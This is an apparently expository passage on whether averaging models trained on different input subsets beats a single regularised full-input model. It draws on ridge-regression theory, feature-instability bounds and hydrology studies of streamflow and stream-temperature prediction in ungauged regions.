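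Ridge regression nearly does that. It minimises the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights, so a larger $\lambda$ gives smaller weights. The squares of 3 and −2 add up to 13, and those of 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 0.5. With the 100 examples above and $\lambda = 10$, ridge regression would change the weights from 3 and −2 to about 0.50 and 0.45. The faulty second record would then cause an error of about +2.7, close to the ensemble's +3.

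LeJeune, Javadi and Baraniuk (2019), in *The Implicit Regularization of Ordinary Least Squares Ensembles*, prove a close connection between the two methods. They average many least-squares models, each fitted to a random share $q$ of the inputs. The inputs are independent, normally distributed and equal in variance. Let $\gamma$ be the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise, on a scale where the predictable part of the outcome has variance 1. For a very large ensemble on a large problem, the expected squared error in predicting that part is

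$$R(q) = \frac{(1-q)^2 + \sigma^2 q^2 \gamma}{1 - q^2\gamma}$$

The first term in the numerator is the error from leaving inputs out. Each input is missing from a share $1-q$ of the members, so its averaged weight is too small. The second term comes from noise in the estimated weights and grows as members receive more inputs. Choosing $q$ to balance the two gives exactly the same error as ridge regression with the best $\lambda$.

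Suppose there are twice as many examples as inputs and $\sigma^2 = 1$. The best share is then about 59% of the inputs, and LeJeune and colleagues' formulas give the following errors.

| Method | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predicting zero | 1.00 |
| Least squares with all inputs | 1.00 |
| One member with 59% of the inputs | 1.00 |
| Average of ten such members | 0.47 |
| Average of very many such members | 0.41 |
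| Ridge regression with the best penalty | 0.41 |

Averaging models that are useless on their own produces a good predictor, but a single well-tuned ridge regression on all the inputs does equally well. Under the theorem's assumptions about the true weights, no linear method can beat that regression, so the ensemble can at best match it.

Later theory gives little reason to expect more from averaging than from a well-tuned penalty. *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (Ruben, Tong and colleagues, 2024) considers dividing a fixed total number of features among several ridge models, and proves that one large model with a well-tuned penalty always has the lowest error. However, these features are random transformations of all the inputs, so the ensemble members resemble those of a seed ensemble more than those of an input-subset ensemble. *Precise Asymptotics of Bagging Regularized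 M-estimators* (2024) finds that averaging ridge models fitted to random samples of the training examples acts like a larger ridge penalty, but that no such simple equivalence holds for the lasso, which penalises the absolute sizes of the weights.

LeJeune and colleagues leave the case of correlated inputs open, but suspect that drawing every input with the same probability is no longer the best choice there. This gap is serious because correlated inputs caused the trouble in the rainfall example. The theorem also assumes that new cases resemble the training data. If input $j$ moves by $s$ while the outcome stays the same, any linear model's prediction moves by $w_j s$, however the forecaster arrived at $w_j$. Both methods can limit this error only by keeping $w_j$ small.

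In the linear case, the ensemble's remaining advantage is mostly control over which inputs are used. A forecaster who distrusts an input can exclude it from some members, whereas a uniform penalty may favour that input, as it can in the problem that Sutton and colleagues built. A heavier penalty on the suspect input would have a similar effect in a single model. With trees or neural networks, the average may be a function that no single member could represent, so these equivalences don't determine whether the ensemble has a further advantage. They do suggest that a fair comparison needs a well-regularised model trained on all the inputs.

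### Feature instability

Ma and Sun (2026), in *Feature Bagging Provides Stability*, ask a narrower question: how much does a prediction change if someone removes one input and trains again? Let $f(x)$ be the prediction with all $d$ inputs and $f^{-j}(x)$ the prediction after retraining without input $j$. Feature instability is the mean squared change:

$$\text{FI} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} E\Big[\big(f(x) - f^{-j}(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

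The expectation covers the randomness of training. Ma and Sun prove a bound for an average of infinitely many members, each trained on a random share $q$ of the inputs. If every prediction lies between $-M$ and $M$, then

$$\text{FI} \le \frac{M^2 q}{(d-1)(1-q)}$$

With $M = 1$ and 21 inputs, the bound is 0.05 when $q = 0.5$ and 0.0125 when $q = 0.2$. The guarantee is stronger when each member uses fewer inputs, because fewer members then depend on any particular input.

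The bound follows from a short calculation. Removing input $j$ means averaging only the members that never had it, so the prediction changes by the covariance between a member's prediction and whether that member has $j$, divided by $1-q$. A member's prediction cannot be strongly related to the presence of every input at once, so the sum of the squared covariances is at most $M^2 q(1-q)\,d/(d-1)$. Dividing by $d(1-q)^2$ gives the bound. The argument does not require the members to be linear or $x$ to resemble the training data.

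In the rainfall example, when only the second record is 6 too high, the two members' predictions lie within 3 units of their average. A version of the theorem that measures $M$ from the centre of the predictions gives a limit of 9 on the instability. Removing either record moves the average by 3, so the instability is 9, equal to the limit. For the model with weights of 3 and −2, retraining without the second record moves the prediction by 12 and retraining without the first moves it by 18, so the instability is 234.

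Real ensembles are finite. For $B$ members, Ma and Sun show that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the instability is at most

$$\sqrt{3}\,\text{FI}_\infty + \frac{6\sqrt{3}\,M^2 \ln\!\big((d+1)/\delta\big)}{B}$$

where $\text{FI}_\infty$ is the instability of the infinite ensemble. They conclude that the number of members should be of the order of $d(1-q)/q$, which is 21 members for $q = 0.5$ and 84 for $q = 0.2$ in the example above. The constants matter, however. With $\delta = 0.05$, the second term is still about 0.75 for 84 members, and it takes roughly 5,000 to bring it down to 0.0125. Actual instability may be far below this guarantee, and in Ma and Sun's simulations it fell as they added members. Ensembles of a few hand-picked subsets, such as the three input selections that Feng and colleagues used, fall outside the theorem because it assumes random draws in which every input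 can be left out.

Small ensembles are most fragile near the interpolation threshold, where a model has just enough weights to fit every training example exactly. A linear model reaches this threshold when it has as many inputs as training examples. Small changes in the data can then cause huge changes in the weights. Suppose one least-squares model receives 50 of 100 uncorrelated inputs and there is no noise. Ruben and Pehlevan's formula gives an error of 0.53 with 1,000 examples and 3.0 with 60, on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1. The error grows without limit as the number of examples approaches 50.

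Ma and Sun find a matching peak in feature instability. Changing $q$ only moves the peak, but averaging many members flattens it. Ruben and Pehlevan suggest giving members subsets of different sizes, so that they do not all reach the threshold at the same number of examples.

Some methods, such as random forests, draw a new shortlist of inputs at each step. Ma and Sun's bounds for these methods grow with the number of steps because an early change affects every later choice. Ma and Sun can prove an improvement over a single model only for short sequences of choices, such as shallow trees.

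A low average can also hide dependence on one input. With 21 inputs and $q = 0.5$, suppose every member trained with slope predicts 1 and every member trained without it predicts −1. The ensemble predicts 0, and removing slope changes this to −1, a shift of half the range of possible predictions. Feature instability is still only 0.05, because removing any of the other 20 inputs changes almost nothing.

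Feature instability also differs from the error that matters under distribution shift. It measures the effect of retraining without an input, whereas a forecaster in a new region usually keeps the trained model and gives it an input whose meaning or accuracy has changed. Ma and Sun report that feature instability helps to explain the gap between training and test error in random forests, but their evidence comes from ordinary test data. Feature instability is also calculated without comparing predictions with the truth, so a model that predicts the same flow for every river on every day has zero feature instability. If both rainfall records read 6 units too high, the average of the two one-record models is off by 6, even though its feature instability is zero.

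## Did averaging over input subsets prevent failures in river regions without gauges?

A held-out region test compares predictions with real flows in a place where the models were not trained, so it measures prediction error, which feature instability does not. In the river experiment by Feng, Lawson and Shen, some networks failed badly in held-out regions, but an average over three input selections had no comparable failure. However, the bad failures occurred in only two of the seven regions, and averaging improved predictions only slightly in the others.

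All scores below for this experiment come from the 2020 preprint and may differ from those in the article that followed, *Mitigating Prediction Error of Deep Learning Streamflow Models in Large Data-Sparse Regions* (*Geophysical Research Letters*, 2021). The article used the same 671 catchments and also tested satellite measurements of soil moisture. Feng and colleagues write in its abstract that the ensemble "greatly reduced catastrophic failures", but they give no scores there.

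### Random hold-out and regional hold-out

Feng and colleagues trained their networks on daily records from October 1985 to September 1995 and tested them on the following ten years. For each of the three input selections (all 26 catchment attributes, five, or none), they averaged the predictions of six networks trained with different random seeds. Each member in their comparisons is therefore already an average over six networks, and the input-subset ensemble averages all 18.

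In the easiest test, the networks trained on all 671 catchments and predicted the same rivers in the later decade. The median NSE was 0.74 with all the attributes and 0.58 without any. This result alone would be a strong reason to keep the attributes.

In a harder test, Feng and colleagues split 531 of the catchments at random into 12 groups and predicted each group with networks trained on the other 11. This setup copied an earlier benchmark, and the networks roughly matched its scores. About 487 training catchments remained each time, scattered among the held-out ones, so most test rivers still had neighbours in the training set. Having such neighbours can hide the fact that a network has learned the effect of slope or soil wrongly.

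The held-out region test also removes neighbouring catchments from the training data. Feng and colleagues divided the country into seven contiguous regions, with an average area of 1.26 million square kilometres and roughly 96 catchments each. They trained on six regions and predicted the seventh, repeating this for every region. They drew the boundaries around groups of river basins rather than by climate or landscape, because gaps in real gauge networks seldom follow climate or landscape.

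Each round of the regional test still trained on about 575 catchments, more than the random test, so a shortage of training data is unlikely to explain the worse scores. The two tests are not fully comparable, because the 531 catchments exclude very large ones and those with uncertain boundaries. A better comparison is with the full-attribute network trained on all 671 catchments, which predicts the same rivers over the same decade. Compared with that network, leaving a region out of training lowered that region's median NSE by 0.10 to 0.60, with an average of 0.22.

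When NSE falls from 0.74 to 0.52, the mean squared error nearly doubles, from 26% to 48% of the flow's variance. Because NSE divides the squared error by this variance, small errors can lower it greatly on rivers with steady or low flow. A model that is always 0.3 millimetres too high but otherwise perfect would score 0.99 on a river whose daily flow has a standard deviation of 3 millimetres, but −8 on one with a standard deviation of 0.1 millimetres. A very low NSE in a dry region may therefore reflect an error too small to matter for flood warnings, though it could matter a great deal for water supply.

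### Scores in the seven regions

In some runs, Feng and colleagues also gave the networks a little local information in the form of a flow duration curve. This curve records, for each level of flow, the share of days on which the river reached or exceeded it. It contains no dates, so it can't show when a flood happened, but these curves exist for many places without usable daily records. A small convolutional network condensed each curve into a few numbers, which the LSTM received as extra inputs. For a catchment without a curve, the researchers used the nearest one.

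The table gives the ensemble's median scores over the whole country. The Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE), another score with a maximum of 1, combines errors in timing, average flow and variability.

| Catchments in the held-out region with a flow duration curve | Median NSE | Median KGE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.568 | 0.556 |
| One in ten | 0.597 | 0.585 |
| One in three | 0.605 | 0.601 |
| All | 0.614 | 0.619 |

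Only the first row is for a region with no flow records at all. Feng and colleagues compare these results with a median KGE of about 0.46 from a global study that held out catchments at random, but warn that the datasets and hold-out methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

Without flow curves, the ensemble's median NSE was higher than that of the best member in five of the seven regions. Feng and colleagues also report an average gain of 0.032 over the full-attribute model, which was not the best member in every region. It is unclear from their wording whether this average covers all seven regions or only the five. If it covers all seven, the Southwest could account for most of it, since a gain of 0.15 there and 0.012 in each of the other regions would give the same average. If it covers only the five, it leaves out the regions where members failed.

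Either way, the gain is modest. Leaving a region out of training lowered the full-attribute model's score by 0.22 on average, and the 0.032 gain is about a seventh of that drop. Adding flow curves for one catchment in ten raised the ensemble's national median by 0.029, so roughly ten curves per region helped about as much as averaging over input selections.

### The Southwest and the Northwest

The worst result came from the Southwest. The reference network, which had trained on local gauges, reached a median NSE of 0.74 there. The full-attribute model trained on the other six regions never exceeded a median of 0.17, even with a flow curve for every catchment. At the median, its squared error was more than three times the reference network's. The models with five attributes or none did better than the full-attribute model.

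Using fewer inputs was not safer in every region. In the Northwest, which includes the Rocky Mountains and has steep gradients in precipitation, the five-attribute model's median score fell below 0.3, and its scores varied widely from river to river. The no-attribute model did relatively poorly in most other regions. Feng and colleagues conclude that it is hard to anticipate when a model will deteriorate badly.

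They report that the ensemble had no aberrantly bad results of this kind. Its lower whiskers in the box plots, which extend towards the worst scores, also tended to end higher than those of the individual models, which is further evidence that averaging protected against very poor scores.

However, members failed in regions other than the five where the ensemble beat every member. Feng and colleagues state that the ensemble came first and the no-attribute model last in five regions, and that the Southwest and the Northwest were the exceptions. Since the ensemble beat its best member in exactly five regions, it must have done worse than its best member in those two, as the average did in the hedging example above.

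Whether the ensemble prevented a failure also depends on which model the forecaster would otherwise have used. Someone choosing in advance would have picked the full-attribute model and so avoided the five-attribute model's failure in the Northwest. Only in the Southwest is there a clear case where averaging could have helped that forecaster avoid a failure. The preprint gives no figures for the smaller models in that region, but the ambiguity decomposition gives a rough idea of how much averaging could help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full-attribute model scored 0.15 on a river there and the other two members scored 0.40 and 0.35. The ensemble would then score at least 0.30, twice the full-attribute model's score.

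### Did the full-input model misread the attributes?

Feng and colleagues think the full-attribute model learned false effects of the attributes because the training data contained too few combinations of them. Networks trained on other sets of inputs have to represent differences between catchments in other ways, so their errors differ and partly cancel in the average.

Two results fit this account. The model given all the attributes did very well on randomly held-out catchments but badly in the Southwest, and removing attributes improved predictions there. If the attributes had merely been uninformative in the Southwest, including them would have done little harm to a network that used them correctly.

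The results would look the same if the network had learned the effects correctly for the rest of the country but those effects were different in the Southwest, as Feng and colleagues infer. More training catchments from the other six regions could correct effects the network had learned wrongly, but could not reveal that the effects differ in the Southwest. An input-subset ensemble might reduce the errors in both cases. One could distinguish the two cases by changing a single attribute in the trained network's input and comparing the change in predicted flow with what hydrologists know about that attribute, but the preprint has no such experiment.

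The Northwest is harder to explain. If attributes cause errors because there are too many to learn from a few hundred catchments, five should be safer than 26. Feng and colleagues suggest that the network may still have overfitted some of the five. Another possibility is that five were too few, since none of them describes the climate. A network might therefore link the effects of snow or aridity to slope, which would lead to errors in a mountainous region with steep precipitation gradients.

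The flow curves provide weaker support. In the regions where they helped, they raised the median NSE by an average of 0.079 for the no-attribute model and 0.083 for the five-attribute model, but by only 0.033 for the full-attribute model. Feng and colleagues infer that the full-attribute model relied mostly on the attributes and made little use of the curves. But the attributes may already have contained much of the same information. In the test on familiar catchments, the curves raised the median NSE from 0.58 to 0.66 without attributes and made essentially no difference when attributes were included.

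Feng and colleagues infer from the ensemble's better scores that the members' errors cancelled. They do not report the correlation between those errors or the spread of the members' predictions, either of which would have measured the cancellation directly.

### How strong is the evidence?

The ambiguity decomposition guarantees that the ensemble's NSE is at least the mean of its members' NSEs, even if varying the inputs didn't help. An ensemble that outperforms a failing member is therefore weak evidence that varying the inputs is useful. The cases where the ensemble outperformed its best member are more informative, because the decomposition doesn't guarantee them.

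Some of that advantage may come from the extra runs, since the ensemble averaged three times as many networks as each member did. If six full-attribute networks together score 0.54 and the errors of every pair of runs are equally correlated, the formula for correlated errors gives the gain from training 12 more with new seeds.

| Error correlation between runs | NSE of one run | NSE of six runs | NSE of 18 runs |
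|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.546 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.552 |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.571 |

At a correlation of 0.8 or 0.9, the extra seeds would account for less than half of the reported 0.032. At 0.6, they could account for nearly all of it, but a single run would then have to be far worse than an average of six. So the input selections probably contributed something. Feng and colleagues do not report a full-attribute ensemble of 18 seeds, which would have settled the question.

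Seven regions are also very few. If the ensemble and the best member were equally likely to win each region, and the regions were independent, the probability of at least five wins for the ensemble would be

$$\frac{\binom{7}{5} + \binom{7}{6} + \binom{7}{7}}{2^7} = \frac{21 + 7 + 1}{128} \approx 0.23$$

Chance alone would produce a result at least this good almost a quarter of the time. Six wins would have lowered the probability to 0.06, and only winning every comparison would have brought it below 0.05.

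Even odds are arguably a demanding standard for the ensemble, because the best member is picked from three in hindsight. If the ensemble were one of four equally good candidates, it would come first in a region a quarter of the time, and the probability of five or more wins would be only 0.013. But this standard is too lenient, because averaging and the extra seeds favour the ensemble from the start. The regions are also not independent, since any two rounds of the test share five of their six training regions, and a quirk of the shared data could affect several results.

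The claim about catastrophic failures has a separate weakness, because Feng and colleagues set no threshold beforehand and judged which results were "aberrantly bad" after seeing them. They show the failures in box plots, whose whiskers may not show how bad the worst scores are. If a whisker ends at the 5th percentile, about five of a region's 96 catchments lie beyond it, and their scores could be arbitrarily low without moving it. A better test would fix a threshold in advance, such as an NSE of zero, and count the catchments below it for the ensemble, for each member and for the full-attribute model with 18 seeds.

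### Later tests on stream temperature

Lawson and Shen also helped test the method on river temperature, which affects fish and the cooling of power plants. In *Deep learning approaches for improving prediction of daily stream temperature*, Rahmani, Shen and colleagues (2021) trained LSTMs on up to 415 American catchments, using weather, measured streamflow and catchment attributes. They made four input selections by removing more and more attributes that seemed redundant or unimportant. The smallest selection kept only a few attributes they considered critical, such as drainage area, slope, land cover and reservoir storage. They trained six networks on each selection, each with a different random seed, and averaged the predictions of all 24.

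In the main test, Rahmani and colleagues held out 40 catchments at random. The ensemble did slightly better than the full-attribute model with every training set. The median NSE was similar for both, but the ensemble's lower whisker was shorter, which they interpret as a substantially lower risk of major failures. In the abstract, they make a weaker claim, calling the ensemble a moderate remedy for overfitting to the attributes.

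This result agrees with the river-flow experiment but adds little to it. The 40 test catchments still had neighbours in the training set. Rahmani and colleagues compared the ensemble only with the full-attribute model, which had a quarter as many runs, and not with the ensemble's best member. They also limited the whiskers in their box plots to 1.5 times the height of the box, so a short whisker doesn't rule out a few catchments with extremely bad results beyond it. They held out five sites in the Northwest as well, but used them to compare their method with an earlier Swiss study, not to compare the ensemble with its members.

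Large errors are also less likely when predicting river temperature than when predicting flow, because the seasons alone explain much of the variation in temperature. The median NSE on the held-out catchments was 0.971. Averaging reduced error slightly, but adding training data reduced it far more. The ensemble's median root-mean-square error fell from 1.70 °C with 85 training catchments to 1.13 °C with 375. Rahmani and colleagues attribute this improvement largely to having more training catchments that were close to the test catchments or similar to them, but an ungauged region lacks such catchments.

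Another group, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, compared several ways of building ensembles to predict stream temperature in unmonitored catchments. The record of their data and code, Willard and Varadharajan's *Dataset for "Machine Learning Ensembles Can Enhance Hydrologic Predictions and Uncertainty Quantification"* (2025), covers 1,362 sites and four kinds of model, three of them neural networks and the fourth XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees. To build the ensembles, they varied the starting weights, training settings, training examples, input features or kind of model, or switched off random parts of a network.

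The conference abstract *The case for using low-complexity models and ensembling approaches for hydrological predictions* (Varadharajan, Willard and Ciulla, 2025) reports that varying the input data or combining different kinds of model produced the best ensembles for both average and extreme temperatures. *Improving Water Quality Predictions with Machine Learning* (Berkeley Lab, 2025), a summary for general readers, describes ensembles as better than single models in every case, including for extremely warm water.

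This is encouraging for input-subset ensembles because the comparison included seed ensembles, which the two earlier studies left out. But "varying the input data" could mean giving members different features, different training examples, or both, and Willard and Varadharajan list the two as separate methods. Neither summary gives any scores, so the size of the advantage is unclear. Accuracy on extremely warm days is also a different test from the river-flow experiment, since a model can predict hot days well at most sites and still fail on every day in one unfamiliar region.

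Varadharajan and colleagues also found that XGBoost was the most accurate kind of model, although its ensembles had less spread than the neural network ensembles. A forecaster might therefore gain more from switching to a more accurate kind of model than from averaging several versions of a weaker one.

Research on ungauged regions has since moved toward combining neural networks with physical models. In *The suitability of differentiable, physics-informed machine learning hydrologic models for ungauged regions*, Feng, Beck and colleagues (2023) used a neural network to set the parameters of a hydrological model that conserves water, instead of letting the network predict flow directly. These hybrids predicted daily flow better than the LSTM in held-out regions, but on randomly held-out catchments they approached or slightly surpassed it, depending on the weather data.

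## Is it better to split the inputs among models or give them all to one?

Forecasters can average hybrids and LSTMs instead of choosing between them, and they can also give each model its own source of weather data. *Ensembling differentiable process-based and data-driven models with diverse meteorological forcing datasets* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) does both for American rivers and compares the averages with a simpler option, a single network that receives every source at once.

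Giving all the inputs to a single network had already worked well. The American river dataset has three weather records, Daymet, Maurer and NLDAS, which each give daily precipitation, temperature, solar radiation and vapour pressure. Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2021), in *A note on leveraging synergy in multiple meteorological data sets*, trained LSTMs on one, two or all three records for 531 catchments, and averaged ten seeds in each case. In a decade outside the training period, the median NSE was 0.82 with all three records and 0.77 with the best single one. In 351 of the 531 catchments, the networks given all three records also beat the best single-record networks for that catchment, chosen in hindsight.

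A network given several records can learn how they disagree. Kratzert and colleagues found that in 325 catchments, Maurer's precipitation matched Daymet's better after a one-day shift, and their all-source network had learned to ignore Maurer's precipitation for the current day. The network also relied on different records in different catchments. Separate models cannot learn such corrections because each receives only one record. However, a correction learned on familiar rivers may be wrong where the records disagree differently, as in the earlier rainfall example with weights of 3 and −2. Testing the network on familiar rivers in a new decade would not reveal this problem.

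### One network or three?

Li and colleagues trained one LSTM on each of the three records and another on all three together. They tested the models on rivers seen in training but in new periods, on randomly held-out catchments, and on seven contiguous held-out regions, the kind of test that Feng, Lawson and Shen had used. The table gives median NSEs.

| Prediction | New periods | Scattered new catchments | New regions |
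|---|---|---|---|
| Best single-source LSTM | 0.736 | 0.703 | 0.578 |
| Average of three single-source LSTMs | 0.808 | 0.768 | 0.656 |
| One all-source LSTM | 0.797 | 0.751 | 0.624 |
| Average of three all-source LSTMs | 0.820 | 0.781 | 0.666 |

Li and colleagues conclude that averaging separate networks works better than merging the records, and warn against indiscriminately feeding all available data into one model. The second and third rows support this conclusion, with the average of separate networks ahead by 0.011 on new periods (0.8082 against 0.7974) and by 0.032 in new regions.

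But that comparison is between three networks and one. In the last row, the all-source network is also run three times, with different seeds, and it has the highest median in every test. Its lead over the separate networks is only about 0.01, too small to establish that merging is better, but these medians do not favour splitting the records when the number of networks is the same.

Averaging three seeds of the all-source LSTM raised the median in new regions from 0.624 to 0.666, so ordinary variation between training runs explains at least part of the single network's weakness. Li and colleagues suspect that the network overfits to redundant information in the three records. If this gave every such network the same bias, averaging over seeds could not remove it.

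The scores also give a rough explanation for why the two averages perform so similarly. Converting the medians to mean squared errors, as if they all described one typical river, gives the following percentages.

| Reduction in mean squared error | New periods | Scattered new catchments | New regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| From averaging three single-source LSTMs | 29% | 23% | 21% |
| From averaging three all-source LSTMs | 11% | 12% | 11% |
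| From using one all-source LSTM instead of a typical single-source one | 25% | 18% | 14% |

Averaging helps the single-source networks about twice as much as the all-source ones, which suggests that their errors differ more. The formula for equally correlated errors gives a correlation in new regions of about 0.68 between single-source networks and 0.83 between all-source ones. But each all-source network is more accurate on its own, and this slightly outweighs the smaller gain from averaging. Wood and colleagues found the same trade-off between accuracy and disagreement with small and large networks.

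In new regions, the three single-source LSTMs predicted the highest 2% of flows more accurately than the three all-source ones, with a median root-mean-square error of 4.74 millimetres a day against 4.88. The all-source LSTMs did better in the other two tests, so this is weak evidence, but a flood forecaster might care more about errors on high flows than about the overall NSE. All these figures are medians, so they don't show which method had fewer catastrophic failures.

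### Does diverse weather data help less in new regions?

Li and colleagues write that the advantages of diverse weather data "appear to diminish" as the tests move from new periods to new regions. They suggest that an LSTM learns the error patterns of a weather record, such as a delay in its rainfall, and that these patterns may not hold elsewhere.

Their evidence is a plot of the catchments where the LSTM beat the hybrid. For each one, they compared the LSTM's lead with how much the hybrid improved when they averaged it over all three records. The improvement exceeded the lead in a smaller share of these catchments in harder tests. The plot therefore covers only selected catchments, and it compares the benefit of more weather data for the hybrid with the LSTM's own performance, which also changes from test to test.

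Across all 531 catchments, averaging LSTMs over the three records raised the median NSE above that of the best single record by 0.072 on new periods and 0.078 in new regions. The gain in NSE was therefore no smaller in new regions, but as a share of the members' error it fell from 29% to 21%. Errors are much larger in new regions, so a similar increase in NSE removes a smaller share of them.

### Different weather data or different equations

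The physical part of the hybrid is HBV, a hydrological model that tracks water as snow, soil moisture and groundwater. The neural network sets only HBV's parameters, such as how fast snow melts, so the model still conserves water in regions outside the network's training data.

Conserving water also has a drawback. If a weather record reports too little rain, an LSTM can learn to predict more flow than the record seems to allow, but the hybrid has to account for all its water. Li and colleagues found that the hybrid was more sensitive than the LSTM to the choice of weather record. The LSTM's flexibility is useful on familiar rivers, where a record's errors may persist, but less useful where the errors differ.

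Adding three hybrids to the three single-source LSTMs raised the median NSE only from 0.808 to 0.819 on new periods, but from 0.656 to 0.701 in new regions. The larger gain in new regions does not establish that differences in model structure matter more than differences in inputs under distribution shift, because the six-model ensemble has twice as many members and the hybrids were also better than the LSTMs in new regions. Three hybrids alone, one for each record, reached 0.685 there, so replacing the LSTMs gave about 0.03 of the 0.045 gain without combining the two types of model.

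Comparing averages of two models is fairer. A forecaster can give an LSTM and a hybrid the same record, or give two models of the same type different records. There are three possible pairs of each kind, and the table shows the mean of their median NSEs.

| Two models averaged | New periods | Scattered new catchments | New regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM and hybrid, same record | 0.791 | 0.729 | 0.633 |
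| Two LSTMs, different records | 0.788 | 0.753 | 0.633 |
| Two hybrids, different records | 0.778 | 0.739 | 0.660 |

In new regions, pairing an LSTM with a hybrid was no better than pairing two LSTMs with different weather data, and worse than pairing two hybrids. Compared with varying the weather data, varying the model structure helped most on new periods. The hybrids seem to have improved the large ensemble in new regions mainly because they were accurate there, although averaging all six models still beat averaging the three hybrids by 0.016.

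The result also depends on which models are available. Li and colleagues added the all-source LSTMs to the ensemble of LSTMs and hybrids, averaging three seeds of each model. The median rose from 0.821 to 0.829 on new periods but fell from 0.705 to 0.702 in new regions. The all-source LSTMs were relatively weak in new regions, where their median was 0.666 even after averaging over seeds.

Better weights could in principle make the combined prediction much more accurate. Li and colleagues searched for the best weights on each river using flows from the test period, which raised the median in new regions from 0.705 to 0.791. A forecaster could not do this, because it requires the flows being predicted. Among the weighting methods the team tried for actual prediction, the plain average did best.

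### Rival measurements are a special case

The three weather records are alternative measurements of the same quantities. A network given only Daymet still receives data on rain, temperature, radiation and humidity, so it loses little without the other two records. The members in the experiment by Feng, Lawson and Shen differed much more, because some had no information about slope, soil or forest.

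Splitting the weather records also protects against fewer errors. Every LSTM in the study by Li and colleagues received the same catchment attributes, so all of them could learn the same false effect of slope. Averaging the LSTMs can reduce errors that come from a particular weather record, but it offers no special protection against false effects learned from the attributes, the suspected cause of the failure in the Southwest.

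Splitting inputs that measure different things can greatly increase error, as in the earlier example with two uncorrelated inputs that both affect the outcome. Splitting and merging weather records gave nearly equal results, but that should not be expected for inputs like these.

### Restricting models to causal features

The most extensive evidence for keeping all the inputs comes from outside hydrology. Many researchers have hoped that models would cope better with distribution shift if they used only the causes of the outcome. Their reasoning is that causes keep their effects when conditions change, whereas a spurious feature, which predicts the outcome only through some local relation, may stop predicting it. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this idea on 16 classification tasks, including income, unemployment, voting, diabetes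 and hospital readmission.

Each task had data from several domains. For diabetes, the domains were racial groups, and models trained on white respondents were tested on people of other races. For every task, Nastl and Hardt used existing research to identify the features that almost certainly affect the outcome, and a wider set of features that might affect it. They trained many types of model on each set and on all the features. They then selected models by their accuracy on held-out data from the training domains and tested them in the new domain.

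In all 16 tasks, models with all the features were the most accurate in the new domain, up to the margin of error. In seven tasks, their accuracy also fell significantly less than the causal models' accuracy did. The causal models' accuracy fell less only in the hospital mortality task, where they predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

The size of the advantage varied widely. In the plots by Nastl and Hardt, accuracy in the new domain ranges from roughly 60% to 80% on the income task, but only from about 82.5% to 83.5% on diabetes. Both ranges include the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome, so on diabetes the choice of features made little difference.

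The causal sets were often very small, with 4 of 25 features for diabetes and 5 of 7,491 for hospital mortality. In seven tasks, the models trained on them did little more than predict the majority outcome. Nastl and Hardt also tested 500 random subsets of the features for each task to see whether another selection would do better. Only a few significantly outperformed the full set, all in a task about whether students answer questions correctly. All of these left out the feature that recorded which skill the question tested. That feature was almost certainly causal, yet removing it improved predictions in the new domain.

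A reply, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025), argues that the result is unsurprising. The effects of several causal features changed between domains, while some non-causal features stayed reliable, and a model with all the features could benefit from the reliable non-causal ones. On this view, it matters more that a feature has a stable relation to the outcome than that it is a cause. A forecaster can check whether the relation was stable across the observed domains, but cannot be sure that it will hold in the next one.

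These experiments are strong evidence against replacing a full-input model with a restricted one. They say much less about input-subset ensembles, because Nastl and Hardt tested each restricted model on its own and did not average the 500 random subsets. An average can be better than a full-input model even if every member is worse. Suppose the full-input model is right 80% of the time, and three restricted models are each right 75% of the time with independent errors. A majority vote of the three is right with probability

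$$0.75^3 + 3 \times 0.75^2 \times 0.25 \approx 0.84$$

In practice the errors would be correlated, and if they were identical the vote would be right only 75% of the time. Average accuracy over a domain also doesn't measure how often predictions are very bad. But the results suggest including the full-input model among the members, since it was usually the best single choice.

### Withholding inputs at random from one model

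An alternative to training separate models on different inputs is input dropout, which randomly withholds some inputs from a single model during training. The model must learn to predict from many subsets of the inputs, which discourages it from relying on any one input or on a precise balance between two.

A linear model makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose training keeps each input with probability $q$, divides it by $q$ to preserve its average contribution, and otherwise sets it to zero. Let $m_j$ be 1 if input $j$ is kept and 0 if not. The expected squared error on one example is then

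$$E\Big[\big(y - \sum_j \tfrac{m_j}{q} w_j x_j\big)^2\Big] = \big(y - \sum_j w_j x_j\big)^2 + \frac{1-q}{q}\sum_j w_j^2 x_j^2$$

The last term penalises large weights, much as ridge regression does. In the rainfall example, suppose both records read 1 and training withholds each with probability 0.1. The penalty is about 1.44 for weights of 3 and −2, but only 0.06 for weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Training would strongly favour the second pair, which are also the weights in the average of the two one-record models.

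Gauch, Kratzert and colleagues (2025), in *How to deal with missing input data*, applied the idea to the same three weather records and 531 catchments to address a practical problem. Forecasting services depend on outside weather data that may arrive late or not at all, and a standard LSTM that looks back over a year can break if even one day is missing.

They compared three designs. The first replaces missing values with zero and adds a marker for the gap. The second, the masked mean, passes each weather record through its own small network and averages the resulting vectors of the available records before the LSTM receives them. The third uses attention, which can weight each record differently. This flexibility brought no benefit. In most catchments the weights stayed close to one third each, so the attention model had learned roughly the plain average.

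The masked mean closely resembles an input-subset ensemble, except that it averages inside the model instead of averaging finished predictions. In a linear version of the rainfall example, the model would have to give each record a weight of about 1 to predict well when the other was missing. With both present, it would average them and make the same prediction as an ensemble of two one-record models. A neural network can instead learn one rule for when all the records are present and other rules for when some are missing, so good performance with missing records does not guarantee that it will predict well when one is faulty.

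Gauch and colleagues also compared these flexible networks with separate LSTMs trained only on the records that remained available. With a single record, the separate LSTMs were usually significantly more accurate, but the differences from the masked mean and attention models were less than a tenth of a standard deviation. For NLDAS, the separate LSTM had no significant advantage over either model. With two records, the differences were even smaller, and Gauch and colleagues consider them probably irrelevant for most practical uses. One network can thus do nearly as well as several specialised ones, at least in this comparison, which tested familiar rivers in new periods.

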